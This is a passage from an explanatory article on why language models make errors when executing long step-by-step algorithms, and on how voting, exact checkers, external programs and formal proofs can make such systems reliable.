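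For Tower of Hanoi, the models were given the binary procedure, and the disks' labels were shuffled so that a memorized solution would not work. The fitted values imply that accuracy falls to one half at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 130 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the Apple team's standard puzzle, where it completed 18% of the 255-move runs. Shuffled labels and binary numbers make each step harder, but familiar solutions may also have helped DeepSeek-R1 on the standard version.

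The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy changed erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods at different lengths. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, reverse the two lists, pair the digits, add each pair and pass the carries along. Accuracy then followed a curve of the expected shape, which supports their suspicion. But the best-fitting q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

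A good fit is also weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can match many gradual declines. A model in which errors grow with the square root of the length, rather than the length itself, fits the data equally well, although q is then often much larger and harder to interpret.

Another experiment provides more direct evidence that attention is involved. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers, then gave it a prompt that labelled each digit with a power of x, as in a polynomial. These labels serve the same purpose as the index hints that help small transformers add long numbers. The fitted length at which accuracy fell to one half rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without labels. The new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the labels may not account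 for all of the improvement.

### Losing the place in a program

A model can also update the state correctly but carry out the wrong instruction. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) studied a language model trained to simulate Python programs. The model alternates between writing out the next command and writing out the value of every variable.

One test was a version of the five-cups problem, with programs that rearrange the values of five variables between 8 and 128 times. A line for three variables might be "a, b, c = b, c, a". The simulator's accuracy collapsed on programs with more than 64 steps, and GPT-5 also got worse as the programs got longer. In most of the simulator's failures, the first mistake was a command other than the program's next line. When Rahmani inserted the correct command at every step, so that the simulator only had to update the variables, it got 90%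 of the 128-step programs right, which corresponds to about one error in 1,200 updates.

Accuracy also depended on the type of data. The model was right every time on programs that applied five functions in a row to data without strings of text, such as numbers and lists, though Rahmani tried only 10 programs of each type. With strings, accuracy was 75% for two functions and 25% for five. The individual string functions averaged 95.3% accuracy, so if errors were independent, accuracy for five would have been about 79%. Rahmani attributes the difference to how text is split into tokens. The same characters can form different tokens depending on their neighbours, so a small change to a string can alter how the model processes all of it.

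Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, used a similar method to test separately whether models can apply a rule once and whether they can keep applying it. The models read a record of a Rock-Paper-Scissors match, inferred each player's strategy and continued the match. Given a correct history at every step, DeepSeek's reasoning model chose the right next action 93.3% of the time and GPT-5 did so 82.5% of the time, so some of their errors in longer continuations came from having to build on their own output. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek's chat model were right only 54.2% and 52.5% of the time, so they often got even single steps wrong. In a related task, the prompt stated the rule instead of leaving the models to infer it, but performance still deteriorated when each action depended on many earlier ones.

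### Which explanation fits

An inability to reason is the least convincing explanation for why models fail to execute an algorithm they were given. A model that follows a rule correctly for 40 or 100 moves can evidently apply it, and several of these models could also write it as a program. An inability to reason is a more plausible explanation for failures on River Crossing, where the models had to find the plan themselves.

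Compounding error explains the general pattern, including the sudden failure as disks are added. But step accuracy varies. It fell during the running sum, and Raju and Netrapalli found that a fixed error rate per token did not fit their data well.

Self-conditioning explains part of that fall for models that answer directly, but whether it affects reasoning models is less clear. Sinha and colleagues changed the answers from earlier turns, which a reasoning model can ignore. A list of Hanoi moves, however, is a single answer, and the model has to read its own earlier moves to continue, so old mistakes could still make new ones more likely.

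The main problem for Rahmani's code simulator was choosing the wrong next action. This error cannot explain failures on the running-sum task with one word per turn, because the user supplies each action. It is compatible with Raju and Netrapalli's account, since a model that copies the wrong line from a long program may have attended to the wrong place. The evidence for these explanations comes from different models and tasks, so it does not show how much each contributes to a typical failure.

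### Models of 2026

Most of these results describe models that developers have since replaced. The models below date from 2025 unless the table gives another year:

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and its 32-billion-parameter Qwen version, DeepSeek-V3 (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Lawsen | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 |
| Khan and colleagues | o4-mini, GPT-4o (2024) |
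| Sinha and colleagues | Qwen3, Qwen3-Next, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 (2024), DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Panda and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B, 7B, 14B), Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (2024), OpenThinker2-7B, Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning, Magistral-Small, Sarvam-30B (2026), Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 (2026) |
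| Raju and Netrapalli | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Rahmani | Code World Model, GPT-5 |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) in chat and reasoning modes, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-8B |

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results wrong in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue", but the article gives no measurements. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University argued in the same article that newer models have raised the difficulty at which they fail, though unevenly, and that most of the time they probably still don't learn the underlying algorithm. Both could be right about Tower of Hanoi, because a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time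 would complete 10 disks about 90% of the time, but 16 disks, with 65,535 moves, only about 0.1% of the time.

Newer tests cover more complicated work. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) tests whether models can follow large manuals to assign medical codes and calculate federal prison sentences. The systems tested often made plausible individual decisions but failed to carry out the whole procedure correctly.

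*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models, including two of the leading ones of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored only about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones, and so did Fable 5.1 when it used the coding tool Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped much less when it used OpenAI's tool, Codex CLI. The models have to design the mechanism as well as carry it through, so these scores don't measure execution alone.

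## Correcting errors by voting, checking and ordinary code

A model that errs once in a thousand steps can be part of a system that completes a million steps without a mistake, as long as the rest of the system catches the model's errors. In 1956, John von Neumann proved in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* that unreliable parts can form a reliable machine if each part errs rarely enough and independently of the others.

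Suppose three copies of a part compute the same bit, and each is wrong with probability η. A majority vote is wrong if at least two copies are wrong, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. With η at 1%, that is about 0.03%. But the part that takes the vote can also fail. If it does so with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε also at 1%, the error settles at about 1.03%, however many stages of voting the bit passes through. Without voting, a bit that passes through 100 such parts ends up wrong 43% of the time. Voting stops helping once ε exceeds 1/6, because errors then build up until the bit is wrong half the time.

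The formula assumes that the three inputs to each vote err independently. To keep errors nearly independent in a long computation, von Neumann carried each bit on a bundle of many wires and shuffled the wires between votes. The chance that most wires in a bundle are wrong falls roughly exponentially with the number of wires.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. Its system, MAKER, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, whereas single models had made mistakes within a few hundred moves.

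MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. The prompt contains the previous move, the current position of the disks, and this procedure:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model replies with the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. No call includes earlier reasoning, so a long history of moves can't interfere with the model's answer. In tests on single moves, error rates stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

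For each move, MAKER keeps calling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards replies that are too long or have the wrong format.

The chance that the right answer wins has a simple formula. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and that particular sequence of votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Turning every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The same ratio therefore holds between the total chances of a right and a wrong result, and since these add up to 1, the chance of a correct step is

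1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99, each additional vote of required lead makes an error about 99 times rarer:

| Lead k | Chance that a step is wrong | Expected wrong steps in 1,048,575 | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

The vote lead that MAKER requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a run a thousand times longer, a lead of k = 6 would give a more than 99% chance of success. An ordinary program counts the votes, so MAKER avoids von Neumann's problem that the components counting the votes can themselves fail.

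Voting works much less well when each reply contains many moves. If each move is right with probability p = 0.99, a 1,000-move reply would be entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts, so MAKER would need an enormous number of calls before enough replies agreed.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't produce a long chain of thought. Its error rate on sample moves was 0.22%. At that rate, the chance of an error-free run is less than 1% with k = 2 and about 99% with k = 3. They ran it once with k = 3, and every move was correct. They had projected a cost of about $3,500, compared with $9,400 for o3-mini, a reasoning model with a slightly lower error rate. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have cost only $1,700 despite an error rate of 3.6%, but the service that hosted it was less reliable.

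The designers supplied both the procedure and its division into single moves. Cognizant's own summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model break up multiplication problems itself, using votes to choose both the breakdown and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is promising, but these tasks take far fewer than a million steps.

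### When the votes share an error

The formula assumes that every step has the same p and that votes are independent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models votes that aren't independent, using nine voters and a condition that can affect all of them at once. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each voter errs 5% of the time, independently, a majority of the nine is wrong about once in 30,000 cases. If something about the question misleads all the voters in 1% of cases, so that each errs 80% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 1% of all cases. That is roughly 300 times as often, and adding more voters doesn't help. Such conditions are plausible for language models, since copies of one model share their training and their prompt. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls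 the result "confabulation consensus": many agents reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning.

Before their full run, Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors by testing the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. But at an error rate of 0.22%, independent errors would coincide on only about 0.05 moves on average, so the test could detect only strong dependence. In the full run, when the researchers repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them and also allowed long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than if errors were independent. Discarding these replies removed some of the shared errors. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

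One move took 18 votes before the right answer won. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg had disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. Some replies read this list backwards and moved disk 13 onto disk 14. These replies disagreed about where to write disk 13 in the new list, which split the wrong votes between two candidates. If they had agreed, the error would have been harder to outvote.

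If the right answer has a probability below one half and all wrong votes agree, voting makes an error more likely. At p = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and under 2% with k = 10. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checker Jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers a side. OpenAI's o4-mini made few errors on any step of Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2, given one call per move and voting with k = 3, completed every run with 14 checkers a side, none with 15, and 96% with 16. A single hard step can explain why the completion rate varies so erratically.

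Most errors came from copying the board, not from choosing the move. O4-mini tended to drop a red checker from a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Transformers are known to have trouble copying repeated symbols. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, though they didn't test this.

Their own remedy, LEAD, looks several moves ahead:

1. The model answers the current step n times. If all the answers agree, LEAD accepts them.
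2. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the move it has already made, and takes each remaining sequence's answer for the current step as a vote.
4. It repeats this until one answer leads by three votes.

Looking ahead can expose a mistake, because a wrong position may lead to a contradiction a few moves later. The starting point also matters. On its hardest step with 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. For o4-mini, the shares of complete solutions were:

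| Checkers per side | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

On the puzzle with 13 checkers a side, which takes 195 moves, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, nearly five times as many as voting. It can also accept a wrong answer if all the votes agree on it. With 17 checkers a side, GPT-5.2's votes agreed on a wrong answer so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial votes to 70.

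They present these results as a possible limitation of MAKER but didn't test its rule for discarding replies. Besides checking the format, that rule requires a position to contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. A similar rule for Checker Jumping would count the red and blue checkers and reject both models' most common errors. A few lines of ordinary code might therefore have removed much of the difficulty that LEAD uses millions of tokens to address.

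### Checking instead of voting

Unlike voting, checking doesn't require the right answer to be the most common one. If a model finds the right next state only 20% of the time, voting will usually choose a wrong one, while a system with a perfect checker needs five attempts on average and never accepts a mistake. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes MAKER's random redundancy from exact local certification.

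Many checkers are themselves language models, which make mistakes. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate the effect. If a model errs with probability ε, and the checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction r of right ones, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are

ε/(1 − ε) × a/(1 − r).

With ε = 5%, a = 10% and r = 5%, about 0.55% of accepted answers are wrong. A second check would reduce this to about 0.06% if the two checks err independently, but would not reduce it at all if both always miss the same mistakes.

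Checking several steps at once, and returning to the last accepted state if the check fails, can take less work than checking every step. A longer interval between checks means fewer checks but more steps to redo after an error. If a check takes c times as much work as a step and the error rate per step is ε, the best interval is roughly √(c/ε) steps. Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, each of which multiplied a number, added another and kept the last 16 digits. The model made an error in about 4.9% of steps, and a check took as much work as 0.874 steps, so the formula gives an interval of about four steps. Without checks, the model completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. With a check every four steps, it completed 99 of another 100 correctly, and each chain took about as much work as 25 steps.

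This success depended partly on ordinary code, which combined each group of four calculations into a single formula for the check. The same code could have computed the answer directly. Error rates in the experiment also varied sharply from one state to another, so newer models have hard steps too.

### Leaving the state to a program

Since copying the state causes so many errors, a designer can have an ordinary program do it instead. Podstawski (2026) did this with six graph algorithms in *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*. At each step, the model reads the graph and the current state and writes one action, such as which edge to add. The program applies the action and produces the next state.

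Podstawski trained two small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, separately on each algorithm and tested them on 150 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes. Before this training, neither model completed a single run correctly. The table gives the results for the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Its last column shows what the step accuracy would imply for runs of average length, about 25 steps, if errors were independent:

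| Algorithm | Steps right | Whole runs right | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 97.3% | 97% |
| Depth-first search | 99.8% | 96.0% | 96% |
| Greedy coloring | 98.8% | 80.0% | 73% |
| Prim | 93.9% | 41.3% | 21% |
| Borůvka | 92.7% | 21.3% | 16% |
| Dijkstra | 83.5% | 13.3% | 1% |

Greedy coloring gives neighboring nodes different colors, and Borůvka's algorithm, like Prim's, finds the set of edges that connects a graph with the lowest total weight. Even with an exact state, a network can make a wrong choice, and one wrong choice is enough to spoil a run. The failed runs probably contained several errors each, since more runs succeeded than would be expected if errors were independent.

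The scoring is strict, because an answer has to match the reference program's even where other answers are equally good. But this doesn't explain all the failures, since in 45% of the Borůvka runs the chosen edges didn't form a tree connecting the whole graph. The program checked only the syntax of each action, so a stricter program could have rejected an edge that closed a loop. Dijkstra's algorithm did worst partly because its actions included the new distances, so the model had to do the additions.

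Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, compared models working alone with models that had tools for handling the state. The task was to evaluate 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. Alone, a model could write out its reasoning but had to finish in one reply. With tools, it repeatedly chose an operator, a program fetched the numbers on either side, the model calculated the result, and the program put that result back into the expression. For 15/5 + 19/3, the stages were:

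15/5 + 19/3 → 3 + 19/3 → 28/3

(The model took two more calls for the last stage, because it treated 19/3 first as a division and then as a fraction.) On expressions with 30 operators, the tools raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions they sometimes made no difference or did harm, since every additional call is another chance to fail. The failures of GLM-4.5-Air over all 1,300 expressions were:

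| | Alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reply cut off or badly formatted | 11 | 90 |
| Operator chosen in the wrong order | not counted separately | 60 |
| Wrong arithmetic | not counted separately | 66 |
| All mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |

Qiao and colleagues also prove that simple search-and-replace tools like these let a transformer of fixed size and precision simulate any given Turing machine. The transformer handles only a small piece of the tape at a time, and its external memory can grow. The proof is far from a guarantee for trained models, since the experiment shows that they can still get the small piece wrong.

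### Letting the model write the program

An ordinary calculator would have prevented all 126 mathematical errors, because it applies the operators in the right order as well as calculating the results. Ordinary code would also have prevented the errors in the puzzles. Models can write a short program for Tower of Hanoi, and a desktop computer runs it for 20 disks in seconds, far faster than an interpreter compiled into the weights would.

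Meyerson and colleagues accept that code can solve their puzzle and reply that they chose it to study long runs. Their method would be more useful for work that no one can program, such as reading a million documents. But the puzzle suits voting unusually well, whereas the steps of such work often have no single exact answer to vote on, and some documents will mislead every copy of the model.

When a computer runs the program, slips in execution disappear, but other errors remain:

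- The program may be wrong. One that adds columns but forgets a carry left over at the end gives the right answer for 3,586 + 2,417 and returns 0003 for 7,586 + 2,417. It makes this mistake every time, which at least makes it easier to find than a random slip.
- The model may translate the problem wrongly. If a question asks for a price after a 20% discount and the model multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.8, the computer will faithfully work out the discount instead of the price.
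- The model may not use the tool, or may call it incorrectly. It may answer a long sum directly because the sum looks easy. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found malformed tool calls among the failures of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which often began with correct reasoning and then lost the required format.

A model can catch some of these errors by running the program and checking the result, as o4-mini did on River Crossing. But planning seems to be the main weakness in longer tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined runs of 20 to 200 steps in software engineering, computer use and science, and found that failures start with errors of reasoning and planning.

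### Proof checkers

Mathematics offers the strongest example of combining fallible networks with an exact checker. In a formal proof, every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A proof checker is an ordinary program that tests each step against these rules, and its core can be small enough for experts to inspect. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. If a network proves a lemma in only one attempt out of 1,000, the search takes about 1,000 attempts. The checker rejects the failed ones, so the network's errors lengthen the search without affecting the correctness of the accepted proof.

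In a discussion among users of the proof checker Lean, one member proposed formalizing the classification of finite simple groups as a standard challenge for AI, and thought the proof was too long for people to formalize (Lean community, 2024). The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of the finite groups that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to Scientific American, the full proof runs to about 15,000 pages, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors.

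Suppose AI agents wrote such a proof in 100,000 formal steps and got each one right with 99.99% probability, independently of the others. They would make about ten mistakes on average, and the chance of making none would be about 1 in 22,000. A checker would reject each faulty step, so the agents could repair it before anything else depended on it.

Only the checker, not the agents, would have to execute an algorithm faithfully. Its verdict applies only to the theorem as written in the formal language, so a wrong translation remains possible here too. If a definition of a simple group left out a condition, the checker could accept a flawless proof of a different theorem. Mathematicians still have to read the definitions and the final statement, but these are far shorter than the proof.

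## What correct steps guarantee about every input

Voting and checking keep most errors out of the final answer, but a network that never takes a wrong step doesn't need them. Researchers can sometimes prove by induction that a network has this property, even though it has infinitely many possible inputs. Let T be the algorithm's step rule and f the network's, and suppose that f(s) = T(s) for every state s that a correct run can reach. Both start in the same state because they receive the same input. If they are in the same state after t steps, that state is reachable, so f and T give the same next state. They therefore agree at every step of every run, however long.

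A network that executes every step correctly inherits everything proved about the algorithm. If the algorithm always halts, or always returns a sorted list or the shortest route, so does the network. States that no correct run reaches don't matter. In column addition of two numbers, for example, the carry is never 2, so the network may do anything with a carry of 2. But one wrong step on a reachable state breaks the guarantee, because some input leads to that state.

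### A finite list of situations

Most algorithms have infinitely many reachable states, so nobody can test them all. But column addition repeats one rule with 200 cases, so if the network's only input at each step is two digits and a carry, 200 tests cover every step of every sum. Something outside the network must then correctly store the rest of the state and move to the next column.

The argument no longer holds if the network can also read its earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) proves that no finite set of tests is then enough. The proof constructs a network from a correct lookup table and one attention head that raises the score of a wrong answer as the run gets longer. For any finite set of tests, a designer can tune the head so that the wrong answer scores highest only in runs longer than the longest test. A version tuned for tests of up to 16 steps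 passes all of them and fails at step 17.

This theorem doesn't show that trained language models contain such a head, and inspecting the weights might rule it out. But the Neural GPU had a similar fault. It passed tests on very long random sums but failed on sums with long carries.

### Recursive neural programs

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) gave what they believed to be the first proof of this kind for a learned neural program. They used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a recurrent network that reads a few cells of a scratchpad at each step and chooses which of a set of small programs to call next. The network learns from complete traces, and Cai and colleagues changed only the form of these traces.

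In the original traces for addition, the program ADD adds a column, moves left and repeats until no digits remain. The network's hidden state carries over from column to column, so its behaviour in the thousandth column could depend on the 999 before it. In the recursive traces, ADD adds one column, moves left and then calls ADD again. Each call starts with the hidden state reset to zero and involves a fixed number of steps, so only finitely many sequences of inputs can occur within it. A verification set is a collection of problems that together produce all of these sequences.

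| Task | Training traces | Without recursion | With recursion | Verification set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | all tests right, up to 5,000 digits | all tests right, up to 5,000 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Topological sort | 6 | all tests right, up to 120 nodes | all tests right, up to 120 nodes | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4 | 30% right at 20 items, 3% at 30 | all tests right, up to 70 items | one list of 10 numbers |
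| Bubble sort | 3 | 7% right at 8 items, 0% at 9 | all tests right, up to 70 items | one list of 10 numbers |

The two addition networks had the same test results, but only the recursive one is guaranteed to add correctly. The 20,181 sums cover every possible transition between neighbouring columns, assuming both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros.

Checking a single list is enough for quicksort because the network receives only whether one number is at most as large as another and a few facts such as whether a pointer has reached the end. Sorting 8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7 produces every sequence of these observations that can occur. For bubble sort, Cai and colleagues had to replace the digits in the network's input with comparison results to keep the set of possible sequences manageable. They acknowledge that the method doesn't work if the network reads raw data such as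 handwritten digits, because there are far too many distinct images.

### A universal machine in 1,857 rules

A universal machine also needs only a finite list of local rules. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses this fact to prove that a language model can simulate any Turing machine. The proof uses Lag systems, which Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system keeps its memory in one string. At each step, it looks up the first two symbols in a table of rules, appends the matching rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

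A small Lag system can add 1 to a binary number. Let # mark the start of the number and let a prime mark the digit that is about to receive a 1. The rules are:

- If the first symbol is 0′, append 1. If it is 1′, append 0.
- If the first symbol is 0 or 1 and the next is 1′, append the first symbol with a prime, because the 1′ will produce a carry.
- If the first symbol is # and the next is 1′, append # and 1, which gives the number a new leading digit.
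- Otherwise, copy the first symbol.

For 11 + 1 in binary, or 3 + 1, the run is:

| String | First two symbols | Appended |
|---|---|---|
| # 1 1′ | # 1 | # |
| 1 1′ # | 1 1′ | 1′ |
| 1′ # 1′ | 1′ # | 0 |
| # 1′ 0 | # 1′ | # 1 |
| 1′ 0 # 1 | 1′ 0 | 0 |
| 0 # 1 0 | 0 # | 0 |
| # 1 0 0 | | |

The result is 100 in binary, which is 4. Five symbols form only 25 pairs, so 25 tests would prove that a network runs this system correctly on numbers of any length.

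The universal system works the same way, but with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. It simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. Fourteen of the rules append two symbols instead of one, so the memory can grow.

To run this system on a language model, Lewandowski and colleagues write each of the 249 symbols as its own pair of tokens. The prompt contains all 1,857 rules, so the model has to find the right one and copy its output. An automated search revised the prompt, using feedback about the rules that the model had got wrong, until none failed. An external loop does the rest:

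1. It takes the first two symbols of the string and puts them after the prompt.
2. It runs the model with greedy decoding until the model outputs a halt marker.
3. It removes the marker and appends the output to the end of the string.
4. It moves one symbol forward and starts again.

Once the model has applied every rule correctly, it follows by induction that every run is correct. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) had checked every rule of a 2,027-rule system on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team later repeated the check on a newer version of that model with the 1,857 rules. Google has since retired the model, so nobody can confirm the result. The published proof therefore uses a Llama 4 model whose weights anyone can download.

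The proof is sound but does little to show how well the model follows algorithms. The prompt supplies the rules, and the loop keeps the memory and determines what the model reads next. An ordinary lookup table would pass the same test. Lewandowski and colleagues even show that networks with random weights can pass if two other networks learn a suitable code for the symbols. They conclude that when a language model fails at a computable task, the cause is the prompt and not any inherent limit. This is true only in the weak sense that a suitable prompt exists for every such task. That prompt may make the model work through an enormous number of symbol pairs. The external loop also differs from normal use, in which a model writes its next token directly after the text it has just read. The loop instead appends the output to the far end of a string that may be much longer than the model's context.

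### Exact arithmetic from small images

Mohsenvand trained a small pretrained model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to do arithmetic with a guarantee. An ordinary program lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model an image of three cells at a time, together with a symbol for the operation. The model outputs a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. The program writes the results into the grid, and nothing else passes from one step to the next. For addition, each of the two digit cells can hold 0 to 9 or be blank, and the carry cell can hold 1 or be blank, so there are 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible views. All operations together have 2,446.

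Long division doesn't obviously fit this scheme, because the next digit of the answer depends on the whole divisor. A method by Donald Knuth solves this by guessing that digit from the leading digits of both numbers. To divide 4,100 by 59, the model uses only 4, 1 and 5, and its guess is 41/5 rounded down, which is 8. But 8 × 59 = 472 is more than 410, so the subtraction ends with a borrow, and the procedure lowers the guess to 7 and then to 6. Knuth proved that if the divisor starts with 5 or more, the guess is never too low and at most 2 too high. For other divisors, the procedure first multiplies both numbers by a small factor. The guessing step needs only 400 views.

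The original model got 12 of the 2,446 views right. After training on the full table, it got them all right, and a laptop can repeat the check in 3.5 minutes. Mohsenvand proved in Lean that getting every view right makes every run exact, provided that the surrounding program is correct and gives the model only views from the table. The proof doesn't cover the program.

The small model made no mistakes on 220 test problems, which included sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of up to 20-digit numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All of their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors are too few to prove that it is less accurate than the small model, but the small model's result doesn't depend on which problems were in the test.

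Researchers can shrink other input sets in a similar way. *Spec2Weights* (2026) certifies networks whose weights a language model writes from a specification. One network applies the Luhn formula, the standard check for mistyped card numbers. There are 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits, but the certificate needs only 145 states. Another network finds the day of the week for every date from 1600 to 2399, and it was exact only after one fault was corrected.

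### Proofs about networks that weren't built for it

Most trained networks don't divide their work into small, separate steps, so a proof has to cover the whole calculation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 151 small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can test all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs, but they wanted to find out whether knowing how the network works could replace most of the tests.

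These networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 makes a number's weight about 3.4 times as large. One proof uses this structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assumes the least favourable order for the rest. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation:

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
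| Test every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Shorter proof using more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, and only the accuracy that the proof can guarantee falls. The explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof that doesn't calculate their exact effect has to assume that they always reduce accuracy as much as possible, and these worst cases add up across the network. Some short proofs guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

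The accuracy a proof can guarantee depends heavily on the explanation it is based on. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn operations similar to modular addition. For one network, a proof based on one explanation guarantees 100% accuracy, while a proof based on a rival explanation guarantees 0%. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) instead uses compact proofs to bound how far a simplified description of a network's activity can be from the real activity.

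Quirke and colleagues have strong experimental evidence, but no proof, that their addition networks use the exact left-to-right method. In one five-digit network, they kept the 48 parts that their explanation includes and replaced the other 104 with their average activity. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, or 62% with a harsher kind of replacement, so the explanation is incomplete. Error-free tests would not be a proof either, because after a million random sums without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in a million at 95% confidence.

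In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified part of a network the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but had to rebuild it first. Somani replaced attention heads with short programs, which produced a circuit with three connections that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The circuit is correct on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The guarantee applies only to the rebuilt circuit on those prompts, and Somani gives a prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails.

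### What can void a guarantee

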